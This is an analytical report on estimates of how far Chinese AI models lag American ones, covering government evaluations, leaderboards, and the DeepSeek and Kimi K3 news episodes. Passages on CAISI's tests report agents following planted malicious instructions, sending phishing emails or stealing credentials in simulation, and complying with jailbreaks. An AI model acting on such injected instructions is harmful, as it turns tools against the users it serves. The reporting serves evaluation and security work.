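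A 3 per cent gap and a nine-month lag can both be correct. If leading models already solve nearly every problem on a test, nine months of progress may add only a few points. Ahmed's figure of nine months is an upper limit on what may happen. A lag that long would be a setback for Chinese developers after their gains in 2026, but it would not be unusual, since Epoch recorded lags of 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025.

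### The US government's own tests

The US government also tests Chinese models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess the state of international competition, the adoption of foreign AI, and possible security flaws or foreign influence in rivals' systems.

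CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

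The differences in security were larger. CAISI gave models simulated jobs, such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions to distract them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details inside the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

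CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. A company choosing a model for customer service would want to know all this, but Arena ranks and mathematics scores do not measure it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the report by saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was fair for some tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, they scored 89.8 and 89.0 per cent.

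In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, judging it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It beat GPT-5 on only one of eight benchmarks, a mathematics contest. But it beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight, which gave China a good claim to first place among open-weight models. Few people were using it, however, and after a month it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

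### How CAISI turns answers into months

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. This estimate relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. In CAISI's version the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions:

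P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving the task. The formula has the same form as Arena's, but it compares a model with a task instead of with another model. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The method can compare models evaluated on different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough.

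CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests that help to place earlier models. It gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the models' abilities to a scale like Arena's, on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The method therefore predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model has an even chance of solving.

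CAISI calculates the lag in months by plotting the scores against release dates. It draws one trend line through the American models that set a new national best and another through the equivalent Chinese models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with a single American model gives the same lag, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

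The lag depends on how fast American companies improve as well as on how good the Chinese model is. OpenAI took about eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If it had taken 12, the same scores would have put DeepSeek about a year behind.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai, was similar overall to an American model released six months before it. The lag seems to have shrunk from eight months to six since May, but some of the apparent progress may come from changes to the tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added a benchmark on exploiting software flaws.

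GLM-5.2 shows how easily one model can support opposite stories. CAISI wrote that the model "lags behind the U.S. frontier". Two weeks later, TNW reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at a record low, partly because GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for agentic coding.

### Objections to CAISI's eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, objected that three of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 report accounted for most of the gap. The published scores support them:

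| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
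| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

In a simple average of the five subjects, the top three rows account for 89 per cent of the difference between the two models. CAISI also ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used its statistical model to estimate the full score.

This makes the eight-month figure fragile, but the three tests may also be the most informative. Both models solve nearly all the mathematics problems, so those problems barely distinguish them. The results at the top of the table matter more to someone who cares about hacking or long programming jobs than to someone who wants help with school mathematics, where the two models are about equally good.

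Brand and Lambert also criticised the way CAISI ran the tests. CAISI gave every model the same basic tools and a fixed limit on text, whereas programmers normally use models through purpose-built software such as Claude Code. Companies train their models to work with such software, so the tests may understate what they can do. It isn't clear which country this hurts more. The two writers also disagree about the true gap, as Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

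Another difficulty is that some of the tests are secret. CAISI built PortBench and has not published the tasks, which involve rewriting a program in a different programming language, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or whether CAISI marked them correctly. But secrecy also helps keep the tasks out of models' training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. The gap could be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek had trained heavily on problems like the public ones, or simply because PortBench is harder. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also dropped between the two tests, from 79 to 60 per cent.

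In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that the statistical method's standard tools were designed for human exams, which have many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and a great many tasks, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's analysis includes only 35 models. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, but that margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which could matter more.

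CAISI may also have a political motive to choose benchmarks that make Chinese models look bad, because it is testing models from its own country's rival. NIST describes CAISI as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Lutnick used the centre's first DeepSeek report to argue against relying on foreign models.

CAISI has taken some good precautions against this. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the DeepSeek V4 results. It ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

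CAISI also publishes results unfavorable to American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its 2025 report had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a large improvement over DeepSeek's 2025 models.

DeepSeek also had an obvious interest in the result. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. A rival government's fixed list of benchmarks is better evidence than a company's selection of its own results, but the best check is a third party with less at stake. Brand and Lambert note that on Epoch's index, open models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind closed ones since DeepSeek R1. CAISI's eight-month figure is just above that range and may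 be somewhat high, but Epoch's data also contradict the idea that DeepSeek had caught up.

### The British estimate for open models

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures a different gap, the one between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In the published results of its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, both open models (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) are Chinese and the closed models are American. The results therefore look like a national comparison, but they would change if an American company released a stronger open model.

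UK AISI wants to know how long defenders have to prepare. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model and ban those who misuse it, but once an open-weight model is released, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately. If open models are four months behind, banks and hospitals have about four months to fix the weaknesses that today's best closed models can find.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other was a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Attacking the best-known one involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

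From these results, the institute estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in tests of models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

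CAISI, testing separately, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. The UK and US governments used mostly different tasks and reached the same result, but they are close allies and tested Kimi K3 together later that month (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

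UK AISI warns against assuming that open models will stay this close. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. The gap is measured by looking backward, so it can't be used to predict how long open models will take to repeat those jumps.

Published estimates of the gap with the leading models vary most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When DeepSeek released it in April 2026, the company estimated that it was three to six months behind, according to crypto.news.

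| Basis of the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, reported by crypto.news | 3 to 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, UK AISI | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, UK AISI | More than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five subjects, CAISI | About 8 months |

All five estimates put the model behind the American frontier, including the two that rest on DeepSeek's own claims. The lag is shortest on the tests DeepSeek selected, and longer on multi-step attacks than on short cyber tasks. Officials can cite the top of the table to argue that China has nearly caught up, or the bottom to argue that the United States is comfortably ahead.

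## How DeepSeek's rise became national news in January 2025

On 27 January 2025, President Trump called the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry. By then, DeepSeek's models had been doing well in technical rankings for a month, and one had been in Arena's top three for several days. The order of events helps to distinguish the alarm caused by the rankings from the alarm caused by other news, such as the popularity of DeepSeek's app and a fall in American share prices.

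### A month of good results

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in the last week of December 2024. According to TechNode (2024), a news site that covers Chinese technology, V3 beat open models from Alibaba and Meta on several benchmarks and matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. These were DeepSeek's own figures, but independent testers at Artificial Analysis also rated V3 highly. It tied for sixth place on their composite index with models including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

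That result appeared in a news report of 27 December, now part of The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025). The report also put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. DeepSeek had used about 2.8 million hours of chip time, one-eleventh of what Meta had needed for its Llama 3 model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the budget "a joke" for a model this good. But Huw Roberts pointed out in his commentary for RUSI that the full cost was significantly higher once hardware, staff and experiments were included.

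People who followed AI closely noticed V3 at once. On New Year's Day, Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, called DeepSeek "the biggest dark horse" in open models, as Jiang and Perez (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post. *China's new AI model claims to beat competitors* (Cheng, 2024), published in China Daily's business section, gave V3's training cost as $5.5 million.

DeepSeek's app reached the US App Store on 10 January, and the company released R1 on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, and specialists quickly agreed. AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025), the 20 January issue of a newsletter that summarises discussion on AI forums, described R1 as "o1-level" in its headline.

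Arena needed a few days to collect votes. On 23 January R1 was third overall, behind two Google models and ahead of o1. This mildly surprised even people who watched the rankings. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) had asked whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within 12 months, and the 88 people who answered put the chance at 30 per cent. It happened after three and a half months. V3 had evidently not ranked that high, and was ninth in early February.

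R1 did even better when Arena adjusted the scores for the length and formatting of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, reports that R1 shared first place on that version of the board with o1 and a Google model on 24 January. Under Arena's old rule for ties, a newspaper could have called a Chinese model joint first in the world that day.

### From specialist news to national news

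| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, and the press reports its low training cost |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app reaches the US App Store |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | R1 is third overall on Arena |
| 24 January | R1 is joint first on Arena's style-adjusted board; DeepSeek's website has 6.2 million visits |
| 25–26 January | The app becomes the most downloaded free app in the US App Store |
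| 26 January | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| 27 January | American technology shares fall sharply; Trump makes his "wake-up call" remark |

The website figure comes from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic. The site had averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December, so traffic had grown roughly twentyfold by Friday 24 January. The app took first place in the App Store that weekend.

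Andreessen, a technology investor and Trump ally, posted the Sputnik comparison on X at 2.16 p.m. California time on Sunday (Booth and Milmo, *Into the deep*, Guardian Weekly, 2025). American stock markets opened about 16 hours later, and by Monday's close technology shares had lost around $1 trillion in value.

Journalists noticed how suddenly the story had grown. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025), published on Monday evening in Washington, reported that R1 had "quietly" climbed an AI leaderboard while engineers compared it with American models. It said interest had jumped in the previous 36 hours, which would put the start on Sunday morning. *AI News* usually keeps to technical matters, but it made an exception in its next issue, *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025), because DeepSeek was "hitting mainstream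 news".

### Which signal caused the alarm

The technical rankings did not cause the alarm by themselves. V3's tie for sixth place had been public for a month, and R1's Arena rank for four days, without provoking a reaction like that of 27 January. When the story broke, coverage treated the rank as a minor detail. An explainer in Fortune (2025) on 27 January mentioned Arena only after DeepSeek's claims about three other benchmarks. Jiang's *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store* led with the download chart and left the Arena result until the end.

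The low training cost, a more popular explanation, also doesn't fit the timing well. The $5.6 million figure was for V3, and specialists had been discussing it since December, so investors had a month to react if the figure alone was enough to frighten them. R1 may have made the cost seem more important, because DeepSeek now appeared able to match OpenAI's reasoning model and not just the older GPT-4o.

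The download chart and the share prices fit the timing much better. The chart was easy to understand, and anyone who doubted it could try the app for free, whereas OpenAI charged at least $20 a month for limited access to o1. But the app's rank was partly a result of the attention DeepSeek already had, as the traffic on 24 January shows. Share prices fell later still, so the fall cannot explain the app's success or Andreessen's post, though it can help explain why the president and Congress were talking about DeepSeek by Monday evening.

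The technical results may also have been the main reason DeepSeek became national news, but with a delay. People needed time to test R1, and reporters had other things to cover, since Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released it. According to Bloomberg Government, some attendees at the World Economic Forum in Davos that week were already citing R1 as a reason for the United States and other countries to do more on AI. So at least some influential people saw the model as a matter of national importance before its app led any chart.

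In early February, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max entered Arena's overall top ten and took first place in its mathematics and programming categories, Global Times reported. It had a stronger claim to be technically first in those subjects than R1 had overall, but Americans reacted far less to it. It had no hit app and did not set off a similar fall in share prices. This suggests that technical rank alone does not explain the reaction to R1. The comparison is not conclusive, because Qwen2.5-Max came after R1, when a strong Chinese model was no longer a surprise.

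Most plausibly, good results persuaded specialists, the free app brought in the general public, and the market fall made DeepSeek a subject for politicians. The rankings helped make DeepSeek's claims believable. A popular app whose model had scored badly would probably not have caused the same reaction.

### How attention spread on Bluesky

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) examines how 17 groups responded to AI topics on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The groups had between 277 and 3,535 members and were drawn from "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users recommend to one another. Six groups had an interest in AI, including AI researchers, artists who use AI and activists who oppose it. The other 11 represented academic fields, from economics to marine biology.

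The researchers collected members' posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 and picked out those containing "deepseek" or "deep seek". Mentions rose slightly after R1's release on 20 January among the groups closest to the technology, including AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. Most other groups hardly mentioned DeepSeek until 27 January.

In nearly all the groups with enough data, activity peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. The study counted people as active for 24 hours after a post, so the peak reflects posts from roughly the middle of Monday to the middle of Tuesday. By then the app had led the chart for at least a day and American share prices were falling. The timing suggests that Monday's market fall and news coverage prompted more of this discussion than the chart did, though much of the coverage was about the chart, so their effects are hard to separate.

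Huynh and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were reacting to the news directly or to other people's posts. They adapted a model of how diseases spread, in which a person who has not yet posted about DeepSeek can start for either reason:

rate of starting to post = β × (number of followed accounts now posting about DeepSeek) + μ

Here β measures the influence of each account a person follows, and μ measures the influence of everything else, such as newspapers. To estimate μ for 27 January, the researchers looked at people who followed no accounts posting about DeepSeek at the time, counted how many started posting about it themselves, and compared this with the rate in a quiet period. They then fitted β to the rise and fall of each group's activity.

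They used β to calculate a "spreading potential", which also depends on how quickly people lose interest and how closely the group's members are connected. If it is above 1, posts can set off more and more posts within the group. If it is below 1, the discussion would die out without fresh news from outside.

| Group | Members who posted about DeepSeek | Direct response on 27 January, compared with a quiet period | Spreading potential at the peak |
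|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 times | 1.28 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The AI researchers' direct response looks small partly because they had already been discussing DeepSeek. Economists had discussed it much less before the news, then reacted strongly but did not spread it much among themselves. They may have been interested mainly in the share prices, but the study did not record what people said about DeepSeek. Among the marine biologists, only 0.4 per cent mentioned it over the two months.

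These results support the view that the release of a highly ranked model was enough to interest specialists but not most other people. They cannot show which piece of news on 27 January mattered most, because the researchers' model treats the app ranking, the market fall and the heavy press coverage as a single event. The researchers chose that date because all three coincided. The model also keeps outside influence at its quiet-period level on every other day, so it wrongly counts the extra posts that followed R1's release as the result of people influencing one another. Members of starter packs tend to be prominent users and may not resemble Bluesky's other users, let alone the American public.

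The study also does not measure national prestige. People who posted about DeepSeek may have thought that China was winning, that the company was lying or that Nvidia's shares were now cheap.

### How the press described it

American business reporters focused on cost. In the Fortune article *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*, Nolan explained that R1 challenged the belief that better AI requires more computing power and more advanced chips. The low cost appealed to reporters because it made the result an upset. DeepSeek had apparently done for a few million dollars what American companies were spending billions on.

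Foreign coverage often had the same theme. Booth and Milmo wrote that DeepSeek had "stunned the US tech giants", and suggested that many other competitors might now be able to join the race. The Chinese-language service of the German broadcaster DW (2025) described surprise at how close DeepSeek had come to its rivals, but focused less on a single company, noting that Alibaba and Moonshot AI had also released models they said could match o1. It quoted the American researcher Dean Ball on how quickly Chinese developers were approaching the frontier.

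The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* made the strongest claim for China. It argued that R1 matched o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning at 2 per cent of the price, and concluded that China "might be in the lead". The evidence did not support that conclusion, because matching one OpenAI model does not show that R1 beat the best American model, and a low price is better evidence of efficiency than of capability. The article's argument that China was becoming the leader in open models was stronger.

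Chinese state media became more confident after the alarm. In December, China Daily had written in a headline only that V3 "claims to beat competitors". On 4 February, Global Times reported the Arena ranks of R1 and Qwen2.5-Max in detail, and quoted a technology blog that called the two companies' models "China's bold move to lead the AI race". Global Times gave the leaderboard more emphasis than Fortune had a week earlier, perhaps because Arena's voters and American founders made the result look independent.

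Other stories accused DeepSeek of cheating or treated it as a threat. OpenAI said that the company might have trained its models on ChatGPT's answers without permission, which would make them seem less of a Chinese achievement and less cheap to develop. Reporters also found that the app avoided or censored topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block the chatbot in Italy because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about privacy.

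These examples show the range of the coverage but not how common each view was. Measuring that would require a large, systematic sample of articles, with separate counts for each country.

### First reactions in Washington

Speaking about DeepSeek at a meeting of House Republicans, Trump said that American industries needed to be "laser-focused" on competing. But he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive", since American companies might be able to use it and avoid "spending billions and billions". A week earlier he had backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. DeepSeek could be used to argue for Stargate because it was close behind its American rivals, but it had also spent much less, which could be used to argue that such a large investment was unnecessary.

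Members of Congress were more doubtful about DeepSeek's claims. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, mentioned a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought American companies could build on the technology if it worked, because it was open.

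The senators also disagreed about what to do. Warner wanted to keep China from getting the most advanced American models. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said the country was "on the right track" but needed incentives to keep building at home. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blamed President Biden's AI policies. Some lawmakers and companies called for tighter export controls, while others wanted more research money or lighter regulation.

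None of the senators quoted by Bloomberg Government mentioned a leaderboard. Most of their proposals predated DeepSeek's success. Trump repeated an existing promise of tariffs on foreign chips, and Cruz was already a critic of Biden's approach. At this stage politicians used DeepSeek as a new argument for what they already wanted, and there is little sign that it changed their minds.

Officials acted faster on security. On 28 January the White House announced that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek, and news outlets reported that the US Navy had told its members not to use the app. Officials were responding to Americans sending their data to a Chinese company. Their actions would have made sense even if R1 had ranked 50th, as long as the app was popular.

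### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik captures the public mood fairly accurately. In both cases, Americans had assumed their country was comfortably ahead, then saw a rival do something they could check for themselves. Amateur radio operators could pick up Sputnik's signal in 1957, and anyone with a phone could try R1. Specialists had some warning both times. The Soviet Union had announced its satellite plan two years before the launch, and DeepSeek had published V3 a month before the public alarm.

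The Sputnik comparison is much weaker as a description of who was ahead. Sputnik did something no American satellite had done, but R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had already released, and still ranked behind two Google models on Arena's main board.

Roberts argued in the RUSI commentary that DeepSeek's success was not a turning point in US–China competition. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest problem, and export controls might not yet have had their full effect. Roberts thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term if progress continued to depend on computing power. He thought a real Sputnik moment was more likely if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different approach, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain, while American companies kept relying on scale.

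Almost two years later, his forecast about capability has held up, since the strongest public models are still American. American technology companies also recovered their lost market value within a year and later exceeded it, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*.

R1 has a stronger claim to be a turning point for open models. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no restrictions. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, called R1 the most influential open release of 2025 and credited it with encouraging other Chinese companies to adopt similar licences. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traced much of that year's progress in open models to R1. Hugging Face hosts such models and benefits from their popularity, but its account is consistent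 with the later dominance of Chinese companies among open-weight developers.

DeepSeek has not produced a second shock comparable to Gagarin's flight, which alarmed Americans again after Sputnik. Huynh and colleagues counted weekly posts about five families of AI models up to August 2026 and found that the R1 episode produced the highest peak, higher than the one for GPT-5's launch. Mentions of DeepSeek then fell to a low level and stayed there, even after the company released the much more capable V4 Pro in April 2026.

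## How Washington used Kimi K3's first place in July 2026

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI caused the next big alarm in Washington when it released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. This time, a leaderboard was part of the story from the first day. Within a week, people in and around the US government had used K3 to argue both for lighter rules on American AI companies and for tougher action against Chinese ones.

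### From a coding board to "America's AI lead"

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot promised to publish them by 27 July. On Arena's front-end coding board, voters preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On the broader text board, K3 tied with Sol and finished above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

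Moonshot claimed less for K3 than many of its admirers did. Its release announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and Sol, and lists a "noticeable gap in user experience" among its limitations. Of the eight coding benchmarks in the announcement, K3 came first on two, Sol on two and Fable 5 on four, including one that Moonshot had built. These results don't contradict Arena's, because front-end coding depends partly on how a web page looks and most of the benchmarks test other kinds of programming.

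Axios warned on the first day that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. By Friday that caution had mostly gone, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The evidence in the article showed only that K3 had caught up with models that had been the best in America a few weeks earlier, and that it cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8. The article left out Moonshot's statement that K3 trailed two American models.

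The article also contrasted K3 with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But CAISI had not yet published anything about K3. On the composite indexes, K3 was between six weeks and five months behind, so the lead had probably shrunk but had not disappeared.

In *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2026), Arena's chief executive said K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". His company benefits when people treat its rankings as news. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction, much like the one to DeepSeek. K3 came out a day before Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai, which O'Brien thought was probably no coincidence.

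### One ranking and three explanations

On Friday 17 July, David Sacks wrote on X that a Chinese model had taken first place on Arena's front-end coding board for the first time. Sacks, a technology investor, had given up the title of White House "AI czar" but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He blamed American bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and warned, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios read the post as a reply to Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

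Sacks had been saying much the same thing for months. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him worrying that 1,200 different state laws on AI could make America lose the race. In June he told a television interviewer that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, could have the same result. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, adding that every month counted. He recommended light regulation when he thought America had a narrow lead, and again when a Chinese model led one leaderboard, so K3 gave him a good example for a conclusion he had already reached.

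Two other well-known figures offered different explanations (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, blamed US immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, questioned why American companies were spending about $1 trillion on AI when China was spending far less, and wanted Congress to investigate.

Marcus was also extending an argument from his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making language models larger would not make them reliable. Khosla himself came to the United States from India as a student. K3's history gives his complaint some support, because Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then built his company in Beijing.

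A coding leaderboard ranking cannot show which of these explanations is right. Khosla would need evidence that visa rules led researchers who might have stayed in America to the Chinese companies where they now work. Marcus would need a fair comparison of what each country spent and what it got in return.

Sacks would need to show that regulation had delayed or weakened an American model, which the timing makes difficult in K3's case. The federal testing scheme President Trump ordered in June was voluntary. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models but lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption in Zimmermann (2026), *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. Those controls affected who could use the models after Anthropic had trained them. Fable 5 was already on Arena's leaderboard, and K3 overtook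 it because voters preferred K3's web pages.

Over the weekend the argument turned to what American companies had done wrong. Sacks attacked "woke lobotomized models" and accused Anthropic of making the country less competitive. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, then called Dean Ball a "supreme idiot" for disagreeing with Sacks. Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, had argued that open-weight models slow progress because they discourage investment in better ones. All three men had worked for the same president and took K3 seriously, but they disagreed about what it meant.

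### The British and American tests

On 23 July, a week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of how well it could attack computers. The first test, ExploitBench, used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack and was scored on how far it got, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. The second test was a simulated company network with 32 steps, which UK AISI also uses to compare open and closed models.

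| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The South China Morning Post report *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the 76 per cent figure as the average for unnamed American models.

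K3 was clearly behind in this field, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The two institutes called their results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a few of their usual tests and calculated K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, while every other model's score was based on more tasks covering more kinds of hacking. K3 also succeeded in only one of ten attempts on the simulated network, and with so few attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders, so even a complete success would not prove that K3 could break into a well-run company.

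The tests covered only hacking, so they do not show whether K3 deserved its first place for designing web pages, which depends on quite different skills.

The same report contained good news for Chinese developers. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. K3 improved on both results about a month later. A newspaper could accurately have cited the assessment as evidence of either a large American lead or fast Chinese progress.

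The finding about safeguards matters more for public safety than the ranking does. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public cannot do that. For an ordinary criminal, K3 and the American models would therefore differ less in practice than the table suggests. Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the assessment.

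The assessment suited the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already claimed American dominance after CAISI's first DeepSeek report. By 27 July the department was saying that the United States still led the AI race, according to *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. As that headline shows, the assessment had settled little. K3's critics in government could now cite its weak hacking results, but its Arena ranking was still available to people who wanted a faster American response.

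### Do rules lose the race?

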